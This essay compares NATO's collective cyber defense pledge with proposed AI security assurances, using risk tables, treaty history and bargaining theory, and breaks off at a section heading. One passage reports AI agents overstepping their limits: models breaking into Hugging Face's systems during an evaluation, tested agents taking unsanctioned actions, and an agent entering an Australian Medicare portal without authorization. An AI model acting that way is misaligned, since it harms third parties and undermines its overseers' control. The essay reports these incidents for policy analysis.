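# Where collective cyber defense fails as a model for AI security assurances

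## The two promises being compared

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Since 1949 its members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Since 2014 they have also held that a cyberattack, an attempt to disrupt, damage or break into computer systems, can be serious enough to trigger that promise. Collective cyber defense is any arrangement in which allied states treat a serious cyberattack on one of them as a matter for all.

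A proposal in AI governance looks similar. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If more states join the race to build such systems, each has more reason to cut corners on safety. One suggested remedy is for the leading AI powers to promise other states protection in return for staying out of frontier development. This promise is an AI security assurance. The state that gives it is the guarantor, and the state that gives up frontier AI is the forgoing state. The natural candidates for forgoing states are middle powers, which have substantial economic or military power but do not lead in AI.

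Anyone drafting such a promise would want a precedent, and NATO's is the obvious one. How useful it is depends first on what NATO has promised, which is less than most people suppose.

### What the treaty commits allies to

Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* is the source of the slogan that an attack on one is an attack on all. If an armed attack occurs against a member in Europe or North America, each of the others must assist it "forthwith" by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each ally therefore decides for itself what action is necessary, and that need not include armed force. A government that sent a team of network engineers could argue that it had met its obligation, provided it honestly thought that was sufficient.

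American negotiators wanted this latitude. According to *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), they worded the clause so that no aggressive European action could drag the United States into a war. They also wanted to avoid having to defend the European colonies that then covered much of the globe. Article 6 therefore ties the pledge to territory in and around Europe and North America, and to forces, ships and aircraft in that area. It doesn't mention computer networks, which nobody had reason to include in 1949.

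Article 5 does not take effect automatically. As The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* explains, invoking it is always a political decision, and the allies must first consult and reach consensus that the event qualifies. This takes time, and the delay matters more for some kinds of attack than for others.

Two less famous articles cover much of the alliance's everyday activity. Under Article 4 the parties consult whenever any one of them believes that its territorial integrity, political independence or security is under threat. This is a low bar, and the only obligation is to talk. Under Article 3 the parties undertake to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack", through self-help as well as mutual aid. Each NATO member has therefore promised to be able to fight, as well as to aid the others. Article 3 has turned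 out to matter a great deal in cyberspace.

### How the pledge reached cyberspace

The allies never amended the treaty to cover cyberattacks. They extended it by declaration, at a series of summits.

NATO took the main step in 2014, when its *Wales Summit Declaration* affirmed that cyber defense is part of the alliance's core task of collective defense. The declaration recognized that cyberattacks could harm modern societies as much as a conventional attack, but it left the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, to decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack should lead to the invocation of Article 5.

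The allies also divided the work. NATO's fundamental responsibility was to defend its own networks. Each ally was responsible for developing the means to protect its national networks, and the others would help in "the spirit of solidarity", a phrase with little legal content.

NATO was deliberately vague about thresholds. Jamie Shea, who then headed its work on emerging security threats, said that week that the alliance discloses neither how grave an attack must be to trigger a collective response nor what that response should be (ITPro, *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list*). An attacker who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it, but keeping it secret means that victims don't know it either.

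NATO reported at the time that leaders at the 2016 Warsaw summit had recognized cyberspace as an operational domain, a setting for military operations in its own right. In the Cyber Defence Pledge adopted there, NATO members explicitly tied the security of national networks to Article 3. They reaffirmed that each state must strengthen its own infrastructure, committed money and training to that work, and ordered an annual assessment against agreed metrics. They reasoned that in an interconnected alliance "we are only as strong as our weakest link". An intruder who gets into one ally's systems may be able to reach another's from there.

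The next change concerned attacks that are individually small. A criminal group's ransomware attack on a hospital does not look like an armed attack, but a hundred of them in a year might do a country as much damage as a bombing raid. In NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), the allies accepted that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. They also stated that a response need not be limited to the cyber domain, so they could answer an intrusion with sanctions or even conventional force. The words "might" and "in certain circumstances" preserved the Council's full discretion.

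Individual allies also kept control of the means of response. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, describes NATO's own role in cyber operations as limited. The alliance conducts no offensive operations itself. The allies' security services hold the capabilities and make them available on request and by agreement. In the 2021 communiqué, the allies refer to "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily", where an effect is what an operation does to an adversary, such as disabling a command system.

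NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), of 8 July, reaffirms an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 but mentions cyber only in passing, among the "space and cyber assets" that complement nuclear, conventional and missile defenses. It says the alliance is "adopting powerful AI models", but adds nothing about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack. Little should be read into this omission, because the declaration is so short. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a commentary from Dublin City University, notes that it has six clauses, against nearly forty in 2024.

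Five days later the Council condemned Russia's persistent cyber activities against allies and partners and announced a stronger framework for bringing cyber effects into the alliance's operations (NATO, 2026). It said it was ready to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing". The 2014 rule and the 2021 extension remain unchanged, though the arrangements supporting them are somewhat better.

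The record allows only a cautious judgment of how well the pledge has worked. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, *Cyberattack on NATO could trigger collective defence clause* (2022), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, called a cyber trigger for Article 5 still "largely hypothetical". Later that year, a cyberattack struck the national information infrastructure of Albania, a member since 2009. NATO expressed solidarity, acknowledged statements by Albania and other allies blaming the Iranian government, and promised to support Albania's defenses, but it did not invoke Article 5. The Council's July 2026 complaint about Russia's "persistent" activities is evidence that the pledge does not stop hostile operations below the threshold. It is harder to know whether the pledge has prevented attacks above the threshold, because an attack that a government considered and dropped leaves no public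 trace.

### Positive and negative assurances

A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if someone else attacks or threatens it, and a negative security assurance is a promise not to attack or threaten it. The terms come from nuclear diplomacy, where states without nuclear weapons have sought both kinds from states that have them.

Article 5 is a positive assurance that every member both gives and receives. Article 1 of the treaty is close to a negative assurance, since the parties undertake to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Allies seldom mention this clause when they explain what NATO is for, because they founded the alliance out of fear of outsiders.

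A guarantor breaks a positive assurance by doing nothing, or too little, when help is needed, and everyone can see that the help did not come. It breaks a negative assurance by acting, and when the weapon is software, the act may be secret. Suppose an AI system of unknown origin breaks into the central bank of a forgoing state. If a rival of the guarantor is responsible, the state will call on the positive assurance. If the guarantor is responsible, it has already broken the negative assurance, and the state may not find out for years. A middle power without frontier AI of its own would plausibly want both promises, and it would need different evidence to believe each.

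### What has been proposed for AI

The idea of trading protection for restraint grew out of a wider discussion about sharing the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader benefits. It identifies three ways of doing this: sharing the resources used to develop AI, such as computing power and data; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the financial proceeds. None of the three is a promise of protection, but the report does include security as a motive for sharing. The countries that host the leading developers might share benefits to enhance collective security, to draw others into safety standards, or to reduce the risks of a race.

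Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful actors could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests. This risk is greater when the benefit is protection rather than cash, because a state that relies on a guarantor for its safety has more to lose by displeasing the guarantor than one that relies on it for a subsidy.

An earlier proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), is closer to a bargain between states. It is modeled loosely on the arrangements that spread civilian nuclear technology while restricting nuclear weapons. Members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI within their borders to prevent catastrophe; to share its benefits, especially with states that would otherwise miss out; and to coordinate to keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems, using export controls on AI chips among other tools. The benefits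 O'Keefe lists are subsidized access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training to build domestic expertise, and money.

*Chips for Peace* differs from an AI security assurance in what members must do and what they receive. A member must regulate any frontier AI it has, but need not give it up. In return, it gets economic and technical goods, but no promise of defense. But O'Keefe identifies a problem that any assurance would also face. The benefits must be generous enough to attract states, yet a state that takes them and then breaks the agreement must not end up stronger. Protection has an advantage here over chips or copies of a model because the guarantor can stop providing it, though this also makes protection less reassuring to the state that receives it.

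Money and access to models may compensate a government for the burden of regulation, but they may well not be enough to persuade it to close its own advanced AI program, particularly if the other side could later cut off the access and keep the technology. Advocates of benefit sharing as a strategic tool have therefore suggested that the United States could also offer security. The largest commitment would be American protection in a regional or global conflict, much as NATO members have now, including the nuclear umbrella in extreme cases. Smaller offers include help with cybersecurity, intelligence on terrorism, and technologies that favor the defender, such as early-warning systems and defenses against missiles and biological weapons.

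The same set of inducements includes promises of restraint. The United States could promise not to build AI systems with certain offensive capabilities, to build systems that would refuse commands that threaten other states, or to forgo certain kinds of surveillance. In the terms above, offers of protection are positive assurances, and offers of restraint are negative assurances or similar to them. Neither kind has to be delivered through AI, and a package could combine a conventional military guarantee with access to a model.

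Even those who favor rewarding states for stopping AI programs raise two concerns. First, the reward gives a government a reason to start a program, or speed one up, so that it has more to bargain with. Second, a concession large enough to persuade a serious competitor may have to change the balance of power between the two sides, for example by giving the competitor a say in how the guarantor uses its most advanced systems. The guarantor may find such a concession harder to accept than providing protection.

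No state appears to have formally offered an AI security assurance in the sense used here, meaning protection or restraint in exchange for renouncing frontier AI. Current diplomacy is about taking part in AI rather than giving it up. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), which presents AI as an "international megaproject", reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The comparison is therefore between a pledge with twelve years of practice in cyberspace and a proposal whose terms nobody has yet negotiated.

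### Why the comparison is attractive

NATO already promises to protect its members against cyber weapons, which nobody can count from a satellite. Governments have long practice in watching tanks and missiles, but malicious code and trained AI models don't take up space the way those weapons do. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that a thief could copy. A state's strength in either field is therefore hard to see before it acts. The allies made their cyber promise without first solving this problem. At their Wales summit, they reasoned from the harm an attack does, whatever the instrument, and the same reasoning would apply to an attack by an AI system.

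NATO members also made the promise without solving attribution, which means establishing, and usually announcing, who carried out a cyberattack. In the Brussels communiqué, they described attribution as a "sovereign national prerogative" in the case of hybrid activities, which combine different forms of pressure and can include cyberattacks. The Council followed that practice in its statements on Albania and Russia. In the Albania statement, it acknowledged what individual allies had concluded about Iran, and in the Russia statement, it took note of statements by the United Kingdom and the European Union. An alliance can evidently express a common position while leaving its members to determine who was responsible. A guarantor of AI security might do the same, at least where the culprit is a third party.

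Both promises also need a threshold. It is hard to define in advance how much damage by intrusion amounts to an armed attack, and it would be no easier to define how much manipulation of markets, infrastructure or public opinion by AI systems should activate an assurance. NATO declined to define its threshold, left the decision to a political body, and later accepted that smaller attacks could together meet it. Considering attacks together looks especially useful for AI, since an automated campaign could consist of thousands of small acts.

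Private companies run much of the infrastructure that attackers target, and at its Wales summit NATO recognized that it could not meet its aims without their technology and expertise, so it set up a partnership with industry. Frontier AI is even more dependent on private companies. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that the leading developers and the largest cloud providers were all American companies. Under an AI assurance, companies would own many of the targets, as they do in cyber defense, but they would also own the systems the guarantor means to use to protect them. A government would therefore be promising something it does not fully control.

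These parallels make a respectable case for the model. The allies extended a promise about invading armies to software by declaration, without a new treaty, although a skeptic twenty years ago could have argued that the promise had no sensible application there. Perhaps they or others could do the same for AI. A NATO member that suffered a devastating AI-driven cyberattack from outside the alliance could already go to the Council, because the existing policy is based on an attack's effects. It is harder to say whether the model reaches states that have no such treaty to extend, or a danger that comes from the guarantor.

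### The argument as premises

All four parallels concern the weapon. A promise of protection also depends on the people who make it and on the situation in which they must keep it, and there the NATO pledge has had help from its circumstances. Set out in full, the argument from NATO to AI rests on these premises about why the pledge works:

1. The attacker is outside the alliance. Allies who pool their defenses are pooling them against someone else.
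2. The guarantor's incentives are fairly stable. What the United States gains from defending Europe changes slowly enough that a promise made in one decade still makes sense in the next.
3. The beneficiaries are allies who share an identity. They have signed a common treaty, and in its preamble they pledge to safeguard a "common heritage and civilisation" founded on democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law.
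4. There is time to decide. The allies can investigate, consult and choose a response before the outcome is beyond repair.
5. Members defend their own networks and can survive a lapse in help. They need not give a protector the run of their systems, and if help comes late or not at all they are weaker but still standing.

The conclusion is that an AI security assurance modeled on the collective cyber defense pledge would also work. This conclusion follows only if the premises also hold for AI, or if the cyber defense pledge never depended on them.

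Of these premises, the fifth has the firmest basis in the treaty and the summit texts. It is Article 3 in practice, and the allies have since committed to spending on it. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, they set a target of 1.5 percent of national output for critical infrastructure, cyber defense, civil preparedness and related purposes, on top of 3.5 percent for core defense, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *NATO vows defense spending boost, names Türkiye next summit host*. The AI proposal also departs most visibly from its model on this premise. NATO requires its members to keep up their capacity to defend themselves, whereas under an AI security assurance the forgoing state would give up a capacity, quite possibly the one it would most need if the guarantor failed to act.

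The second premise looks weaker than it did a decade ago, even for NATO. In the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026), Torrey Taussig and Philippe Dickinson note that the word "ironclad" had appeared in the opening of each of the last five summit communiqués, yet it still drew attention in 2026. Allies could no longer take the wording for granted after announcements of American troop withdrawals and because senior officials had been openly ambiguous about hypothetical Article 5 cases. The first premise came under strain at the same summit, when President Trump renewed threats to annex Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member.

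Cases like these suggest that a difference between NATO and an AI assurance counts against the model only if NATO has not had to live with the same weakness and no available remedy would remove it. If NATO has managed despite the weakness, the premise was never essential, and its absence from the AI case proves little. A real difference may also be repairable by a treaty clause, a technical safeguard or a group of guarantors in place of one. Each of the five premises needs checking on both points, beginning with the assumption that the danger comes from outside.

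## When the protector is also the threat

Read literally, NATO's Article 5 would cover an attack by one ally on another. But the founders had the Soviet Union in mind, and the alliance's procedures are suited only to an attack from outside. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so an ally that attacked another would keep its seat on the Council. Because NATO decides by consensus, the attacker could then block any common finding that an attack had taken place. Individual allies could still help the victim, but not through NATO.

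A middle power weighing an AI security assurance has a different problem, because its only plausible guarantors are the states with frontier AI, which are also the states best able to harm it with that technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. An official in Seoul or Brasília would put the United States and China near the top of any list of both possible guarantors and possible attackers.

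### Why the state needs two promises

If the attacker is the guarantor, a positive assurance commits it to defend the victim against its own attack, which a government that has decided to attack won't do. A guarantor could be sincere about repelling everyone else, and spend heavily on doing so, but that would tell the forgoing state nothing about how the guarantor itself will behave.

A second guarantor would fill part of the gap. If the United States and China each gave a positive assurance to the same state, each would be promising to help if the other attacked it. But each would have to be willing to confront the other on that state's behalf, and the arrangement would fail if the two agreed to divide influence between them.

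So the forgoing state also needs a negative assurance, and the scope of that promise matters. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar assurance in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggesting that the United States could aim to demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. This would serve American security, because a rival that sees American AI as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action. It is encouraging that a guarantor has a selfish reason to offer restraint, but the reason applies to adversaries. A forgoing state is less able to take preventive action, so the guarantor has less need to reassure it.

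Survival is also a low standard. A guarantor could read the cabinet's messages, dictate the terms of a trade deal and decide which ministries get the best AI models without threatening the state's survival.

### What the bargain does to total risk

Some invented numbers show how the two promises interact. Suppose that, in any year, a middle power faces a 6 percent chance of a serious AI-enabled attack by outsiders and a 2 percent chance of one by its would-be guarantor. Its total risk is about 8 percent. (Adding the two is a slight simplification. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 7.9 percent.)

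The guarantor now offers a positive assurance that halves the outside risk, from 6 percent to 3. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls from 8 percent to 5, and the assurance is worth having. But the state must forgo frontier AI in return. If doing so raises the guarantor risk from 2 percent to 5, the total is back at 8 percent.

| Situation | Risk from outsiders | Risk from the guarantor | Total |
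|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Promise halves the outside risk; guarantor risk unchanged | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Same promise; forgoing raises the guarantor risk | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Perfect protection from outsiders; guarantor risk still raised | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Promise halves the outside risk; a negative assurance removes 60% of the raised guarantor risk | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The bargain makes the state safer only if *r* × *A* is greater than *d*, where *A* is the outside risk, *r* is the share of it that the promise removes, and *d* is the number of percentage points that forgoing adds to the guarantor risk. In the example, *r* × *A* is half of 6, or 3 points, and *d* is also 3, so the gain is zero. Even a flawless positive assurance can't remove more than the 6 points that outsiders contribute, so if forgoing pushed the guarantor risk above 8 percent, no amount of protection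 against outsiders would make up for it.

Small differences in annual risk add up. If the chance of a serious attack is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 40 percent, and at 8 percent a year it is about 57 percent.

The example treats all attacks as equally bad, but they may not be. If an outsider wants to wreck the power grid and the guarantor wants only a trade concession, the guarantor's 5 percent is less alarming than it looks. It is more alarming if the guarantor wants lasting control over the state's decisions.

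Everything then depends on the size of *d*, and there are serious arguments on both sides. A state that gives up frontier AI loses some ability to detect an AI-enabled intrusion, to retaliate for one, and to bargain by threatening to build its own systems. But a leading AI power might sabotage a competing program it feared, and it would not have that reason to act against a state without one. If a country's main danger was an attack on its AI laboratories, forgoing frontier AI could lower the guarantor risk, which would make *d* negative.

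The size of *d* also depends on what the state could have built otherwise. Abecassis and colleagues think that mid-sized economies likely face insurmountable barriers to developing frontier AI alone. A country in that position gives up little by promising not to develop it. But they also argue that such countries could develop competitive models together by pooling computing power, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, they count 87 who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If they are right, a state that forgoes frontier AI gives up its place in a joint project that could have protected it from every leading power, including the guarantor. Such a project would be expensive, and its backers concede that it would probably need much more investment to keep pace. *d* is probably small for a country with no partners and no prospect of developing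 frontier AI, but considerable for countries such as France, Japan or South Korea, whose restraint a guarantor would want most.

### Coercion that a government intends

Open attack is the crudest way a guarantor could harm a state it protects, and probably the least likely. A state that doesn't build frontier AI must either import it, which Abecassis and colleagues call dependency, or do without, which they call weakness. Under dependency, the supplier can copy sensitive data that passes through its models, restrict or degrade the service, hold back its best capabilities, build its own values into the systems and push for better terms of trade. A state that does without avoids these risks but falls behind, perhaps so far that AI-enabled cyber operations make its conventional defenses obsolete.

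Most of the items on the dependency list would not break a promise not to attack. A supplier that gives one customer last year's model has not used force, and can attribute the decision to export policy or limited capacity. The pressure may still be severe if the customer is a hospital system or a tax authority, since citizens can't switch to another tax authority. To help against coercion, a negative assurance therefore has to explicitly prohibit political cut-offs and the copying of government data, and require equal access to defensive capabilities.

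Drafting the list is easier than enforcing it. Dennis and colleagues note, in discussing how to share AI's benefits, that courts can enforce domestic promises, while international commitments often have no robust enforcement. They cite the long-standing United Nations target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, which five of 31 countries exceeded in 2023. The other governments had no hostile intent, and their spending was easy to measure. A promise not to tilt a model's behavior in the guarantor's favor would be much harder to check.

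### Harm that no government ordered

A forgoing state might also suffer harm from its guarantor's side without anyone in the guarantor's government wanting it. OpenAI (2026), the American developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents under test that month took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, though the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

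Neither incident set one state against another, but a third, in Australia, came closer. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address the responsible agency uses to collect security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

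Australia has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951. Its own security agencies did not notice when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying of the agent's action that "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to". The agent took no personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. He phoned OpenAI's chief executive to protest.

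Protesting to the company made sense under existing law. A state is normally responsible for a private firm's act only if the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. A government also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, but a victim would have to show that the government knew of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. A plain negative assurance would not have covered any of the three incidents.

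Should a guarantor owe redress anyway? States have sometimes agreed to take responsibility for what their companies do. In the 1930s, Canada and the United States went to arbitration over damage that a private smelter in British Columbia had done to land in Washington State, and the tribunal held Canada responsible. Space law is stricter. A 1972 convention makes a state liable for damage on the ground caused by any object launched by that state or from its territory, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

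An AI assurance could borrow the stricter rule. The guarantor would answer for serious harm by frontier systems that its companies build and run, and the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone ordered the harm. This suits the forgoing state because it usually can't tell an accident from an operation disguised as one, and a rule that depended on intent would reward the disguise.

The rule has its own problems. A guarantor might willingly pay compensation as the price of a deniable operation. Money is also a poor remedy for a state that has lost control of its own institutions. And responsibility may be spread across several countries, as in the UK test, where a British public body was running models from two American companies. Under space law, the victim of a joint launch can claim the full amount from any of the states involved. The same approach could work here, though a guarantor would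 want a cap on its liability.

In most cases, prompt notice may be worth more than money. Australia needed to know in June, or August at the latest, that someone had been inside its systems. It has turned to its own law to get prompt notice in future. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, with a suggested offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. A forgoing state could pass the same laws, but it might hesitate to prosecute a company that also ran its defenses.

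### Threats from inside NATO

NATO has faced threats from its own members too, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. In the most recent case, Trump pressed for control of Greenland from 2025 and refused to rule out force. In January 2026, several allies sent troops there at Denmark's request, ostensibly for training. Trump responded by announcing a 10 percent tariff on eight NATO members, which would rise to 25 percent in June and stay in place until there was a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland" (Fortune, 2026).

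Within days the president backed down. After meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump dropped the tariffs and announced a "framework of a future deal", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The future of Greenland and NATO after Trump’s Davos deal* (2026). He also ruled out taking the island by force, while claiming to have secured total and permanent American access, according to Reuters' *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal* (2026). NATO's spokeswoman said the coming talks would aim to keep Russia and China from gaining a foothold (DW, 2026). The alliance had turned a dispute with its strongest member into a question about outsiders, which it knows how to handle. But Ma (2026), in *Trump backed down from NATO tariffs over Greenland*, called the crisis only temporarily defused, and the threats had resumed by the Ankara summit in July.

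Denmark kept its territory intact through January, and it is hard to say exactly why. Article 5 was of little use, since the United States could have blocked any joint decision. But Denmark had other protections that didn't come from the American guarantee, including an army, allies willing to send soldiers, and membership in a European trading bloc large enough to answer tariffs with its own.

Cyprus had much less protection against its own guarantors. At independence in 1960, it agreed not to unite with any other state, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its independence and security in return. The guarantors also reserved a right to act, alone if necessary, to restore the settlement if someone broke it. Cyprus was never a NATO member, but all three guarantors were. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup by supporters of union with Greece. Five days later Turkey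 invaded, citing its right as a guarantor. It eventually occupied more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. Britain had bases and soldiers on Cyprus but did not use them to stop Greece or Turkey.

The bargain with Cyprus resembles an AI security assurance more closely than anything in the NATO treaty does, because a small state renounced an option and received protection from stronger ones. Cyprus had both kinds of promise from three guarantors, and two of them turned on it. Russia later turned on Ukraine, which it had given assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Turkey based its legal argument for invading Cyprus on the clause that allowed a guarantor to come to the country's aid. A clause in an AI assurance that allowed the guarantor to enter a forgoing state's networks during an emergency would carry a similar danger. In the earlier arithmetic, the positive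 assurance could itself add to *d*.

NATO survived the Cyprus crisis, although Greece left the alliance's integrated military command for six years. NATO preserved the relationship among the guarantors, but this did little for the Cypriots.

American surveillance of allied leaders was a milder wrong, but it is the closest of these cases to what an AI power might do in secret. In October 2013, German reporters revealed evidence that the US National Security Agency had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The White House replied that it was not monitoring the chancellor and would not do so, but did not say whether it had in the past. Germany then sought a bilateral agreement against spying, in effect a negative assurance, and failed to get one. In January 2014, President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose,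 which the United States, as guarantor, would judge for itself.

Germany could be angry and carry on because eavesdropping on a chancellor doesn't threaten the country's existence. How Germany found out is more worrying for a forgoing state. The case came to light in a year of unprecedented leaks from inside the American intelligence services, not through Germany's own checks on the Americans. A state that estimates its guarantor risk at 2 percent is basing that figure only on the misconduct it knows about.

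These cases show that NATO's premise of an outside adversary is only roughly true. For most members in most years, allies have posed far less danger than Moscow, and the pledge has worked well enough. When the danger did come from an ally, the pledge did almost nothing, and the victim relied on its own strength or went without help. AI security assurances share this weakness, but a forgoing state would have fewer means of its own to cope with it.

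### The nuclear umbrella

Defenders of AI assurances have a good reply in the American nuclear umbrella. For decades the United States has promised to protect West Germany (later a united Germany), Japan and others with nuclear weapons. Throughout that time it could easily have destroyed any of them, and they knew it, yet they renounced nuclear weapons of their own and relied on the American ones. If a protector's ability to destroy the state it protects made a guarantee worthless, this one should have failed, but by most accounts it has been among the more successful security arrangements in history.

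The reply is right that being able to harm someone is not the same as being likely to. A middle power that refused every protector stronger than itself would have no protectors. The allies worried mainly that the United States would fail to defend them, not that it would attack them. Charles de Gaulle built a French nuclear force because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

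The nature of the weapon gave the allies much of their confidence. A nuclear strike on an ally would have destroyed whatever the United States could have wanted from it, and could not have been carried out secretly. Nuclear threats were also useless for small demands, since nobody would have believed that the United States would destroy Hamburg over steel tariffs. In the notation used above, the guarantor risk was close to zero and stayed there when the allies gave up their own weapons, while the Soviet army in central Europe made the outside risk large. Almost any believable promise would therefore have passed the test.

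AI lacks all three of these properties. An AI-enabled operation could take control of a country's finances or communications and leave them intact for the attacker to use. The victim might never learn who was responsible, or even that an operation had taken place. The guarantor could also choose how much harm to do, from slowing a service to disabling a port, so it could use AI even in a minor dispute.

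Nuclear weapons sometimes hurt allies by accident. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the sea ice, although Denmark's declared policy barred nuclear weapons from its territory. American and Danish crews cleaned up the site. Many of the workers later blamed their illnesses on the cleanup, and in 1995 the Danish government paid them compensation. Such accidents were rare, partly because a bomb does nothing until someone moves it or sets it off. Companies run AI agents continuously, in large numbers, on networks connected to everyone else's, so a guarantor's AI has many more chances to cause an accident.

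The US nuclear umbrella also rested on giving allies a voice, and this might carry over to AI. From 1966, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group let non-nuclear members help discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons, and some of those members trained their own pilots to deliver American bombs. The United States kept the final decision, but its allies knew the plans and the people involved. A comparable body for AI could let states that forgo advanced AI see what the guarantor is building and object before it deploys a system that can be used against them.

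The United States also needed its allies for bases, troops and territory from which to face the Soviet Union, and this need restrained it more than any treaty clause did. The United States needs some middle powers in a similar way today. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can make, and on memory that comes largely from South Korea. While that lasts, an American government has strong reasons not to bully either country. A guarantor whose AI could replace those suppliers would have fewer such reasons, so its promises would be weaker.

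## Whether a growing AI power can bind itself

A promise is a credible commitment if others have reason to believe that the promiser will keep it. Sincerity is not enough, because governments and their interests change. A stronger reason is that the guarantor would lose more than it would gain by breaking the promise. This may be true of an AI assurance when it is signed but not a few years later, because the gain from breaking it can grow as the guarantor's AI becomes more powerful.

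### A promise that expires

Suppose that a guarantor would lose 10 units of value in trade, alliances and reputation by breaking a negative assurance. At signing, it would gain only 4 units by breaking the assurance, so it has no reason to. But as its AI improves, the gain doubles every year while the loss stays the same.

| Time since signing | Gain from breaking the promise | Cost of breaking it | Does the promise hold? |
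|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 year | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 years | 16 | 10 | No |
| 3 years | 32 | 10 | No |

The promise fails about 16 months after signing, even if the guarantor was sincere. A state that foresees this will refuse to sign, because by the time the promise fails, it will have closed its own frontier program and have little to fall back on.

Raising the penalty tenfold, from 10 to 100, postpones the failure by only three years and four months. Making the penalty grow with the gain would work better. If it kept doubling, from 10 to 20 to 40 while the gain went from 4 to 8 to 16, the promise would never fail. A fixed penalty of 10 would also be enough if the gain leveled off below 10.

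Growth affects a positive assurance differently. As the guarantor's AI improves, defending another country's networks should take fewer resources, which makes the promise to help easier to keep. But the guarantor may also need that country less, and so lose less by breaking the promise.

### The theory of shifting power

The underlying theory comes from research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. War is destructive, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. They may fail to reach one because each side hides its true strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining can also break down when each side knows the other's strength and resolve.

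Suppose two states are dividing a stream of benefits, and the stronger one will soon be the weaker. The declining state can secure a share by fighting now, while it has the advantage. To prevent this, the rising state must promise it at least as much in future. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no court can hold it to its promise. Because the declining state foresees this, it fights while it is still stronger.

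Powell's condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each secure by force, B is the total value of what they are dividing, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. Peace fails when the first is larger.

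In a simple case with very patient states and a single jump in power, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a jump of more than 25 percentage points makes the declining state fight. A slower rise gives the two sides time to renegotiate at each step.

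A middle power that wants to act while it still can will refuse to sign an AI treaty, and keep its own program or join someone else's, rather than attack the United States.

Powell also discusses bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Frontier AI is plausibly another, since giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation. Powell reports a surprising result from the political scientist James Fearon that the two sides never fight if power shifts smoothly with each concession. Instead, one side makes a series of demands, each of which the other is just willing to accept. A state that forgoes frontier AI could therefore lose a great deal without ever reaching a point where resisting made sense.

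### Why NATO has not had this problem

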